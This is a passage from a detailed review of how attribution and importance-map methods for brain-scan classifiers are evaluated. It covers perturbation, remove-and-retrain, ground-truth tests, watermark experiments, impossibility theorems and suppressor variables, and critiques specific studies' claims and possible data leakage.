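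*NormMoX* (2026), an autism model tested on 1,035 people, expresses each brain measurement as a deviation from a typical brain. Resetting a deviation to 0 therefore replaces that measurement with a typical value, which is more meaningful than a blank if the norms are accurate for the person being tested.

### Counterfactual scans

A generative model can also redraw the whole scan as it might look with a different diagnosis. The new scan is called a counterfactual image, and subtracting the original from it gives a map of what changed. ICAM-Reg, the system of Bass and colleagues, combines the classifier and the generator in one model:

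1. One encoder turns the scan into a "content" code for features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the individual shape of the brain. Training penalises this encoder if another network can tell the diagnosis from the code.
2. A second encoder produces an "attribute" code for features related to the diagnosis, and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from it.
3. To translate a scan, the program draws random attribute codes until the classifier assigns one to the opposite class.
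4. A generator combines this code with the person's own content code to produce the new scan. A penalty during training keeps the changes small.
5. The program repeats the draw and averages the resulting maps. Their variance shows how much the map depends on the draw.

Bass and colleagues first checked whether the translated scans changed class. They took scans from a large British health study and translated those of people aged 70 to 80 to resemble those of people aged 45 to 60. An independent classifier labelled 82.2% of the translated scans as young, compared with 93.8% of real young scans and 12.2% of scans translated by an earlier system, VA-GAN.

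They then compared the maps with real changes in the brain. Some ADNI participants had one scan before and one after progressing from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease, about two years apart. Subtracting one scan from the other gave a map of the actual change. ICAM-Reg translated scans between these two diagnoses, so the target was a less affected brain rather than a healthy one. Its maps correlated with the real change at 0.655 in one direction and 0.611 in the other, compared with 0.360 and 0.354 for occlusion.

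These correlations are good evidence that ICAM-Reg's maps resemble real tissue change, but weak evidence about what any classifier used. ICAM-Reg distinguished the two diagnoses with only 60.7% accuracy, and the separate network used for the occlusion maps reached 61.7%. There is little reason to expect a faithful map of such a poor classifier to match the course of the disease. The comparison therefore tests the difference claim, whereas occlusion is designed to test the use claim.

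The generator may also learn differences that have nothing to do with the disease. In the data used for these comparisons, the Alzheimer's patients were older on average than the people with mild cognitive impairment, so a translated scan may show some ordinary ageing. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that the real change between two scans also includes ageing, so checking against it would not expose the problem.

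### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers also use perturbation to test maps made by other methods. For a deletion curve, they overwrite the highest-scoring 1% of voxels, then 2%, 5% and so on, and plot the model's probability for its original prediction at each step. If the map ranks the voxels well, the probability should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked scan and restores voxels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

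Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, drew both curves for 450 test patients with one of two brain tumours, glioma or meningioma. Their network classified 96% of these patients correctly. They compared maps from four depths of the network, with Layer 4 the deepest. For the 420 patients with confident, correct predictions, they also replaced the top 10% of voxels with the average value of each MRI channel and measured the drop in confidence. They then subtracted the drop caused by masking the same number of random voxels.

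| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Extra drop in confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.584 | 0.919 | 0.233 |
| Layer 2 | 0.616 | 0.851 | 0.291 |
| Layer 3 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.072 |
| Layer 4 | 0.506 | 0.887 | 0.217 |

Different maps score best on insertion and deletion, which may be partly due to redundancy. If the model's output is f = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the signals from the two hippocampi, restoring either hippocampus to a blank scan brings back the full output, so a map can do well on insertion by highlighting only one. Deletion lowers the output only after both are removed, so a map has to highlight both to do well.

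An experiment by Pagonis and colleagues casts doubt on their view that a positive extra drop means the highlighted region drove the network's confidence. They made the Layer 4 map with an added decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the scan. Blanking the classifier's deepest features in this calculation should have made the map a poorer account of the diagnosis, but the extra drop rose from 0.217 to 0.396 overall and from 0.309 to 0.856 for meningioma.

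They suggest that the altered map may capture features outside the tumour that help to identify meningioma, which usually grows at the brain's outer edge. This is possible, but overwriting a large part of that edge also produces a very odd scan. Masking random connected regions of similar size and shape would be a fairer control than random masking, because scattered voxels leave the outlines of the brain largely intact.

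Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, ran a similar test on seven datasets, including ADHD, schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease. They ranked brain regions or voxels by gradient and replaced patients' values for the top-ranked ones with the averages from healthy controls. The predicted probability of disease fell faster than when they replaced random features. They presented this as a check that their model extracts "genuine pathological signals".

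The result supports the claim that the network uses these regions, but not the stronger conclusion about the disease. Suppose patients were scanned more often than controls on a machine that brightens the frontal lobes in its images. A network could learn to use the brightness, the gradients would rank the frontal lobes highly, and replacing them with control averages would lower the disease probability. The curve would look the same even if the frontal lobes had no pathology. Zhang and colleagues designed their model to separate disease from age, sex and, where they had the information, scanning site. This makes the problem less likely, but the masking test cannot show whether the separation worked.

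### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with unfamiliar inputs:

1. Train a network and compute an importance map for every training and test example.
2. Overwrite the top-scoring fraction of features in each example with a fixed value.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training data and measure their accuracy on the altered test data.
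4. Repeat for larger fractions and for a random ranking. The ranking with the steepest fall in accuracy wins.

The new networks were trained on images containing the fill value, so its unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy. Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, or 450 networks for each dataset of photographs.

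A more serious problem is that remove-and-retrain tests a new network, so it measures what information remains in the data rather than what the original network used. Suppose a network uses only the left hippocampus, although the right one carries the same information. A faithful map would highlight only the left. If the left were removed from the scans, a new network would learn to use the right, its accuracy would not drop, and the map would fail the test.

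Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that redundant features can hide one another's importance. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. They illustrate the method with artificial data in which 4 of 16 features carry information about the label and all 16 share a noise signal. They remove features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy falls quickly unless the model is retrained, in which case it holds until all 12 are gone.

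They treat the early fall as an error of the test without retraining. But the best linear model for these data gives weight to the uninformative features, because they help it subtract the shared noise from the four informative ones. The test without retraining was therefore right that the original model depended on the uninformative features, though the test with retraining was right about the data.

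A map can score better on remove-and-retrain after losing information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred importance maps of photographs, which cannot add such information, and the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Maps seem to score better when the pixels they mark for removal form solid patches. When the researchers removed half of each bird photograph at random, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% if they formed a single rectangle. The same bias probably applies to brain scans, where neighbouring voxels are also similar. The bias matters less for a table of connections, which has no obvious equivalent of a solid patch.

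### A ranking of methods for autism

Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, used remove-and-retrain to compare seven importance methods on data from 408 autistic people and 476 controls at 17 sites in ABIDE, a public collection of brain scans. They reduced 6,670 correlations between brain regions to 1,000 and trained a small network, which reached 98.2% accuracy. They then set between 1% and 99% of the top-ranked correlations to 0 and retrained the network each time.

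Integrated gradients gave the steepest fall in accuracy, closely followed by DeepLIFT and two related methods. LIME did little better than a random ranking. In an earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (2024), the methods already differed after the top 1% of features were removed. Using integrated gradients, their preferred method, Vidya and colleagues found that brain areas involved in vision were the most important. They concluded that the network had captured genuine neurobiological markers of autism.

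The ranking is useful evidence that integrated gradients found correlations that helped predict the label in this dataset, but it does not establish that the method explained the original network most faithfully. Whether the correlations are markers of autism depends on why they predicted the label. The very high accuracy is a concern because brain imaging studies commonly report accuracies between the mid-60s and mid-70s, according to the systematic review *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection*.

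One possible explanation is how the researchers reduced 6,670 correlations to 1,000. They repeatedly fitted a classifier to the diagnosis labels, discarding the least useful features each time. *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* (2018) warns that selecting features on the entire dataset before cross-validation leaks information about the test labels. With thousands of correlations and only 884 people, many will match the labels by chance, and selecting on the entire dataset would favour those that also match in the test participants.

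Vidya and colleagues describe the selection as part of preparing the data, before they describe the five-fold cross-validation. If they ran the selection once on everyone's data, the 98.2% is too high. Remove-and-retrain would not reveal the problem, because each new network would start from the same 1,000 correlations. The winning method might then be the one best at finding chance matches. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, a 2026 audit of Parkinson's disease models, makes the general point that importance scores inherit the properties of the evaluation design. This objection does not apply if the selection was repeated within each training fold.

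In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter evaluation, testing each model on sites that had played no part in its training. They used 871 people from the same collection and the same 116 brain regions. The area under the curve was 0.648 for a graph neural network and 0.679 for a simpler classifier. The pipeline they originally audited had a reported accuracy of 0.999, mostly because its inputs included questionnaires whose answers directly determined the labels. Because that pipeline was a different one, their audit does not show that the 98.2% is wrong, but it makes an independent test on new sites more pressing.

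### What a perturbation changes

Vidya and colleagues also say that their visual markers provide "specific targets for intervention development", but their experiment changed only the model's input, not the participants' brains. Setting the correlation between two visual areas to 0 leaves all the other correlations unchanged, whereas a treatment that altered the visual cortex would probably change many of them at once.

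Perturbation is a causal experiment, because the researcher edits the input and observes the result. It shows that the edit changed the network's prediction, but predicting what would happen if a doctor changed the patient's brain requires evidence about the patient.

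## Do the maps show what the network uses?

An importance map is faithful if its scores reflect what the trained network uses. If a network diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a mark that one scanner leaves in the corner of the image, a faithful map highlights that corner, and a map that highlights the hippocampus is wrong even if it looks sensible. The claim that a map shows what the network uses depends entirely on faithfulness, and so does any argument that uses the map to draw conclusions about the disease.

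### Why faithfulness is hard to test

Suppose a patient's map highlights the cerebellum, which Alzheimer's disease largely spares. The network may have used the hippocampus and the mapping method got it wrong, or the network may have learned something odd about the cerebellum and the map is accurate. The map looks the same in either case. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) warns that evaluations easily confuse wrong maps with accurate maps of poorly trained networks, and proposes a metric to separate them.

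Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict people's age from brain scans, then applied it to 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy controls. Multiple sclerosis enlarges the brain's ventricles. According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), the ventricles raised the predicted age more in patients than in controls, which suggests that the network treated the disease's effects as ageing. According to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, the ventricles contributed less to the predicted age in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the damage. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network trained from a different random start.

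Siegel and colleagues say that the two accounts cannot both be true, but this doesn't quite follow, because the methods measure different things. If the predicted age levels off once the ventricles are very large, the ventricles could account for much of the prediction even though small changes in them no longer affect it. But DeepLIFT can handle this levelling off, and its results still agreed with SmoothGrad's, so levelling off probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

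Researchers mostly judge maps by eye, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of attribution methods for volumetric scans. Judging by eye would not help here, because both accounts are plausible. Insertion and deletion curves are not a reliable test either. They gave conflicting results for the brain tumour maps of Pagonis and colleagues, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports the same problem with small photographs.

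Julius Adebayo and colleagues made an early attempt at a more objective test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. This erases what the network learned about the diagnosis, so a map that barely changes cannot have depended on it. A method that only traces the edges in a scan would fail. But passing is a minimum requirement. A method that shifted every score three centimetres to the left would produce wrong maps and still pass, because its maps would change with the weights.

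### Brain scans with a known answer

A stronger test needs a network whose source of information the researchers know in advance. Some earlier studies inserted artificial lesions into scans, but a network may treat these differently from real tissue. Siegel and colleagues left the scans alone and changed what the network had to predict. They used scans from about 45,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and set four kinds of task:

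1. Predict one measurement of one brain structure, such as the volume of the left caudate, after removing whatever that measurement shares with the rest of the brain. There were ten such measurements.
2. Detect an "artificial disease" that combines two of these measurements. For example, the "patients" with one disease had a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus.
3. Predict the total volume of white matter lesions, which lie in different places in different people. Separate software had already outlined each person's lesions.
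4. Predict age. Nobody knows exactly which regions a network should use for this, so the team only checked whether the maps agreed with 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing.

The design depends on the correction in the first task. A network asked for the raw volume of the hippocampus could estimate it partly from the ventricles, since both change as the brain shrinks with age, so a map that highlighted the ventricles might be right. To prevent this, the team collected measurements of many other structures, found the main patterns in how they vary together, and subtracted the part of the hippocampal volume that these patterns predicted. The remainder is roughly how large the hippocampus is for that brain.

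To check the correction, the researchers blanked out the target structure and trained new networks on the altered scans. A network trained on full scans explained 72% of the variation in corrected hippocampal volume, compared with 4% for one trained on scans without the hippocampus. The figure fell to zero for seven of the ten measurements. The exception was the brain stem, where 31% remained. The paper gives the margin blanked around each structure as both 20 mm and 2 mm. If the wider figure is right, the experiment locates the signal only to within 20 mm.

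The main networks were 3D ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer convolutional design. They explained between 27% and 88% of the variation in the corrected measurements, depending on the task. On the artificial diseases they were 83% and 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for always answering "healthy".

Siegel and colleagues scored the maps with three measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls inside the correct region. The true-positive rate is how often the correct region is among the three highest-scoring regions in the brain. The false-positive rate is how often a map scores places more than 2 cm from the correct region above the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it.

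### What the known answers showed

The table gives true-positive rates for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, and false-positive rates for LRP and SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer, as is usual. The range for LRP covers four common combinations of its rules.

| Corrected measurement | Grad-CAM finds region | SmoothGrad finds region | LRP false positives | SmoothGrad false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
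| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

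Grad-CAM was inconsistent, finding the caudate 84% of the time but almost never the hippocampus. Its coarse resolution could be the cause, so the team also tried earlier layers, which give finer maps. One layer group earlier, it found the hippocampus 65% of the time but the caudate only 8% of the time. No layer worked well in all cases, and researchers in a real study would not know which one to choose.

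LRP's typical fault was highlighting areas far beyond the target, especially high-contrast structures such as the ventricles and the brain stem. SmoothGrad did well on nearly everything and was the best method at locating individual white matter lesions, though 22% of its maps for the postcentral gyrus contained false positives. The overall pattern was the same with a second network design, DenseNet-121.

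These results matter for the Alzheimer's maps described earlier, because Dyrba and colleagues and Böhle and colleagues both used LRP. Böhle and colleagues mainly used the rule with β = 0, which is also the main rule in the combination that produced false positives in 72% of the hippocampus maps. False positives are areas that a map highlights in addition to the correct ones, so they give little reason to doubt that the Alzheimer's networks used the hippocampus. They give more reason to doubt the less expected parts of the maps, such as the frontal areas that Böhle and colleagues found in one patient.

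Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP's most basic rule, performed well, so Siegel and colleagues do not conclude that LRP is fundamentally flawed. They suspect the problem lies in the more elaborate rules that researchers chose for their clean outlines of objects in photographs. These rules may pull importance towards sharp boundaries, discard evidence that lowers the prediction, or magnify the effect of unusually bright and dark voxels. The team has not yet tested these explanations separately. They discussed how to implement LRP with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of its original developers.

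DeepLIFT also did well. The team prefers SmoothGrad partly because it needs no baseline, and they consider both an all-zero baseline and an average brain hard to justify.

### The reversed ranking on photographs

To find out why two popular methods, LRP and Grad-CAM, failed on brain scans, Siegel and colleagues applied all the methods to 7,769 ordinary photographs in which someone had outlined the main object. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM placing a large share of their importance inside the outlines and SmoothGrad doing comparatively poorly. The team concludes that LRP and Grad-CAM suit photographs but not brain scans. Grad-CAM, for example, is based on the assumption that late layers represent whole objects built up from simpler parts, but a white matter lesion may be just a patch of unusually bright voxels, which an early layer can detect.

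This is plausible, but the outlines are a poorer benchmark than the corrected brain measurements, because a network may recognise a dog from its snout alone, or partly from the grass behind it. A method that highlights the whole dog would score well even if the network had ignored most of it. The outlines could therefore account for part of the reversal. Either way, a method's success on photographs is a poor reason to trust it on brain scans.

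### Context outside the target

The brain test has its own weakness, which is that blanking the hippocampus can show that the network needs it but not that the network ignores the rest of the brain. Suppose h is the size of the hippocampus and g is the size expected from the rest of the brain. The network has to predict h − g, so it needs information about both. But the correction makes h − g unrelated to g, so g alone can't predict it. Blanking the hippocampus therefore reduces the network's performance to zero even if the network normally uses the rest of the brain as well.

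In their supplement, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may need such context, and that this could plausibly explain importance outside the target. They argue that in medicine a method should prioritize regions directly related to what the network predicts. That is sensible for finding diseased tissue, but it is a different standard from faithfulness. The ventricles are a convenient guide to general shrinkage, so the network may use them, and some of LRP's "false positives" may be correct. Altering the ventricles and checking whether the predictions change would help settle this.

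The objection does not explain away Grad-CAM's errors. The networks could not make these predictions without the target region, so a map that leaves it out is wrong. SmoothGrad's results are still good evidence that it finds the most important region, though perhaps not that it finds everything the network uses.

*Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* also used a simulated disease, where the correct answer is known, to test counterfactual scans that could differ from the original only in shape. For a highly accurate classifier, the changes in these scans closely matched the simulated disease. This is encouraging for counterfactual methods, but a less accurate classifier might use only part of the simulated pattern, and a faithful map should then show only that part.

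### Watermarks on cats and dogs

LRP's attraction to the ventricles raises the possibility that some maps mainly show whatever stands out in the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained small convolutional networks to tell the animals apart in three settings:

- Confounded: a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue.
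- Balanced: it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal.
- No watermark: the networks never saw it during training.

The networks in the confounded setting learned to use the watermark. Their area under the curve was 0.92 on new photographs with the same imbalance but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks in the balanced setting scored about 0.89 on both.

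Clark and colleagues then mapped each test photograph, with and without the watermark, using five methods: deconvolution (an early relative of the gradient), integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole photograph. If importance scores reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher in the confounded setting than in the balanced one.

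The ratio was only slightly higher. In all three settings, the ratio was around 2 when the watermark was visible and around 1 when it was not. Depending on the method, the watermark's visibility explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, produced a similar pattern.

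Training did affect the maps. The maps gave the watermark more importance in networks trained without it than in the others, and the difference between these networks and the balanced ones explained between 10% and 33% of the variation. Someone using the maps to look for shortcuts would therefore be most suspicious of the networks that had never had a chance to learn the shortcut.

In the methods' defence, the watermark may really have affected all the networks. A balanced network might use it to work out what the animal underneath looks like. For networks trained without the watermark, the area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photographs carried it, so it clearly influenced some of their predictions. A faithful map could therefore highlight the watermark in every setting. On this view, the experiment shows that importance scores cannot identify informative features,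 but it does not show that the scores are unfaithful.

This defence is weaker against a second experiment. Clark and colleagues reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet with GradientSHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance scores of the area it covered. The same happened with integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced settings. A map of what a network used should not depend on which colour is encoded as zero. The scores probably changed because these methods, as used here, multiply by the pixel's value or by its difference from zero, so pixels with larger numbers tend to get larger scores.

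A separate experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles supported the same conclusion. Brightening a photograph increased the importance that every method except deconvolution assigned to lightness, and darkening the photograph reduced it. This happened whether or not lightness had been a clue to the right answer during training.

### From photographs to brain scans

The results do not transfer directly to brain scans, but the same problem could easily arise there. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that favours bright patches would highlight lesions even if the network had not used them. Siegel and colleagues' lesion task is therefore weaker evidence for any method, because the lesions are bright on the type of scan they used. Their first task is more convincing because the putamen does not stand out much,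 and a method that only followed contrast would have trouble finding it.

Researchers usually align brain scans, unlike photographs of pets, so that the same structure is in roughly the same place in everyone. Importance that comes only from contrast should therefore appear in both patients and controls, and subtracting one group's average map from the other's should remove much of it. Subtraction will not work for structures whose contrast or size changes with the disease. In Alzheimer's disease, the ventricles grow as the surrounding tissue shrinks, so they would stand out more in patients even on a map that did not depend on the network.

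Dyrba and colleagues gave their network grey matter maps, on which a shrunken hippocampus has lower values, but smaller hippocampi got higher importance scores. The importance map therefore does not seem to simply reproduce the brightness of the input, which is some evidence that it depends on the network. This evidence is not very strong, because LRP divides up the disease score, and people with a small hippocampus tend to have a higher score to divide.

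Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's good results on brain scans do not show that it would pass the watermark test. Reversing the brightness scale should affect SmoothGrad less because it does not multiply by the input, but deconvolution does not multiply by the input either and still gave the watermark high importance in every setting. Siegel and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, which many brain studies use. LRP, the main method that both teams examined, did badly in both studies.

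Both teams mostly used standard settings, so a defender of LRP could reply that careful tuning would help. Clark and colleagues discuss a proposal to choose a method's settings by how well its maps match regions that people have marked as correct. They object that such marks are usually unavailable. They also argue that a method tuned to highlight known lesions is a biased test of whether the network uses them, and may miss features the experts did not know about. This objection is strongest for scientific discovery, where the goal is to find features nobody has marked. It is weaker against tuning on tasks like the corrected brain measurements, where the task's design determines the correct answer and the tuned method could then be applied to a different problem.

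### Agreement across training runs

Most researchers cannot build a task with a known answer for every disease, so they need an easier way to judge a map. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis*, compared seven metrics for doing this on maps from eight attribution methods, using structural scans from UK Biobank and ADNI and several network designs. A good metric should score maps highly if they agree with three kinds of clinical evidence: voxel-by-voxel comparisons of tissue, associations with regional volumes, and radiologists' judgement.

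Many widely used metrics barely correlated with this evidence. Several also depended heavily on the network's design, so they could score one map higher than another for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. The only metric that did well throughout measures how similar a method's maps are when researchers retrain the same network from different random starting weights.

This finding is useful for anyone choosing among methods, but the study validated the metrics against clinical relevance, not faithfulness. An edge-detection filter ignores the network, so it would score perfectly for agreement but fail the check with randomised weights. Using both tests is better than using either alone. The map should change when the network's weights are randomised and stay much the same when the network is retrained on the same task.

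Even then, two equally accurate networks may not have learned the same thing. If the left and right hippocampus carry almost the same signal, one network might rely mainly on the left and another on the right. Faithful maps of the two networks should then differ, which would lower their score on the agreement metric. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean. In the example, a faithful ranking must put the left hippocampus first for one network and the right first for the other, while a stable ranking must give the same order for both networks. Leaving the two tied avoids this conflict, and is probably the most useful answer for a pair of hippocampi anyway.

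### A limit on integrated gradients and Shapley values

Another theorem applies even to a single network with uncorrelated features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, a positive score can be no better than guessing for predicting whether increasing the feature would increase the output, though people often read the score as a sign that it would.

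A single feature is enough to see why. Let x measure how much the hippocampus has shrunk, with a baseline of 0 and a patient at x = 1. Consider two networks:

- In network A, the disease score rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1, and keeps rising.
- In network B, it rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at x = 1, and keeps falling.

Integrated gradients gives the hippocampus an importance score of 0.5 in both networks, because the scores must add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's. Shapley values give the same result. Neither method's score distinguishes the two networks, even though a little more shrinkage would raise the disease score in network A and lower it in network B.

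The general theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. As before, a method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline (or its average output, if there are many baselines). A method is linear if, when a network adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

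The theorem also requires two conditions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a blank or average scan nearly always does. Second, the family of possible networks must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient's scan and in many different ways farther from it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this second condition.

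Suppose a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the importance score alone. Call the success rates that the user can guarantee for the two kinds sensitivity and specificity. Under these conditions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin already achieves 1. The guarantee has to hold for every network in the family, so the theorem does not show that integrated gradients is wrong about any particular diagnostic network. If a network is close to linear, the scores are informative, but a user would have to know from some other source that it is close to linear.

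The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient measures the slope at the patient's own scan and uses no baseline. In the example, the gradient would be positive for network A and negative for network B. It gives no guarantee about larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the failures the theorem allows occur in real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the effect with the importance scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

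This doesn't necessarily contradict SmoothGrad's success on brain scans, because the two studies addressed different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues asked what happens when a single pixel changes, which usually has very little effect on a network. Siegel and colleagues smoothed the maps and asked which region mattered most. A map can locate a region well but still poorly predict the effect of changing one voxel in that region.

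To test how a network responds to changes in its input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it on many altered inputs instead of computing an importance score. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a network is sensitive to ten given pixels, detecting over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. To find out whether a slightly larger hippocampus would lower a patient's disease score, a researcher could enlarge it in the scan by various amounts and record the score each time. The edited scans would still need to look like real brains, but the researcher would not need a baseline or a rule for dividing up the prediction.

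## Features that help prediction but carry no information about disease

A network may rely on a feature that does not differ between patients and controls, as in the earlier example of the hippocampus and head size. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor if it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. An importance score can therefore mislead a reader about the disease even if it perfectly reflects how much the network relies on each feature.

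Head movement during functional MRI is a realistic source of suppressors because it distorts the measured correlations between many pairs of brain regions. Suppose a disease strengthens connection A, and movement inflates the measured strength of connections A and B by the same amount. If patients and controls move equally on average, B is useless for diagnosis on its own. But a high value of B suggests that the person moved a lot, which would have inflated A too. A network that subtracts B from A will therefore diagnose better than one that uses A alone, and a faithful map will highlight both connections. If patients moved more than controls, B would predict the diagnosis on its own and would be a shortcut.

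### Two measurements, one signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues reduced the problem to two measurements in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013):

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Here s is the disease signal and n is unrelated noise, such as the effect of movement or heartbeat. Suppose s and n both have a mean of 0, with variances of 1 and 4. The variance of x₁ is then 5, of which the disease signal contributes 1. So x₁ alone explains 20% of the variance in s, and x₂ alone explains none.

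A linear model that gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of w produces

x₁ + w × x₂ = s + (1 + w) × n

Setting w = −1 cancels the noise. The model, with weights (1, −1), then recovers s exactly, so adding x₂ raises the explained variance from 20% to 100%. Because the two weights are equal in magnitude, anyone who reads them as evidence about the disease will conclude that x₂ reflects it as strongly as x₁ does.

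In the brain test of Siegel and colleagues, the hippocampal size expected from the rest of the brain was a suppressor in the same way.

The sign and rank of a feature's weight do not show whether it is a suppressor. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups differ on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two measurements is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, with the same sign, so keeping only the top-ranked feature would discard x₁, the one that differs between the groups. The correlation with the group label is 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

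### Turning weights into patterns

The weights of a linear model describe how to combine the measurements to recover the signal. Most readers want to know how strongly the signal appears in each measurement, which Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. They proved that, for a model with one output, the pattern is

a = Σw / var(output)

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. In the example, the variances are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4, so

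Σw = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The output is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). The correction works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. The output no longer contains noise, so its covariance with x₂ is zero.

The team tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal of interest appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distracting signal appeared in the upper-left and upper-right. Three versions of logistic regression all put large weights in the upper-right corner, where the signal of interest was absent. Across the three versions, the correlation with the true map of the signal ranged from 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights and from 0.96 to 0.99 for the patterns.

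They also extracted five components of the alpha rhythm from a real EEG recording of a person resting with closed eyes. A single electrical source in the brain could reproduce each component's pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.96, but it reproduced the weights poorly, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.56. The true sources were unknown, but weights that no plausible source could produce don't reliably show where the rhythm came from.

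The correction is less reliable when the model is inaccurate. Suppose a model trained on too little data learns the weights (1, −0.5). Its output is s + 0.5n, with a variance of 2, and the pattern is (1.5, 1). The suppressor gets a substantial score again because the output still contains noise. This score is useful for understanding the model, but it would mislead someone studying the disease. Haufe and colleagues advise checking a model's accuracy before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

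For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label, which a researcher could calculate without training a model. In the simulation, this covariance did as well as the corrected weights. For other models, the pattern and the covariance with the label can differ. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* predicts age from brain connections and calculates each connection's covariance with the predicted age rather than the actual age, so the result describes what the model's predictions reflect. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same correction to classifiers trained on connections between brain regions.

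### Association as a requirement

Non-linear networks can use suppressors too, but they have no single list of weights to correct. Haufe's group therefore proposed a requirement that any importance method could be tested against. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a genuine statistical dependency with the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this the statistical association property. For a diagnostic network, a method has the property if

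feature j gets a non-zero importance score ⇒ feature j is statistically associated with the diagnosis

The implication holds in only one direction, so a method can have the property and still miss informative features. For example, a method that scored every feature 0 would have it.

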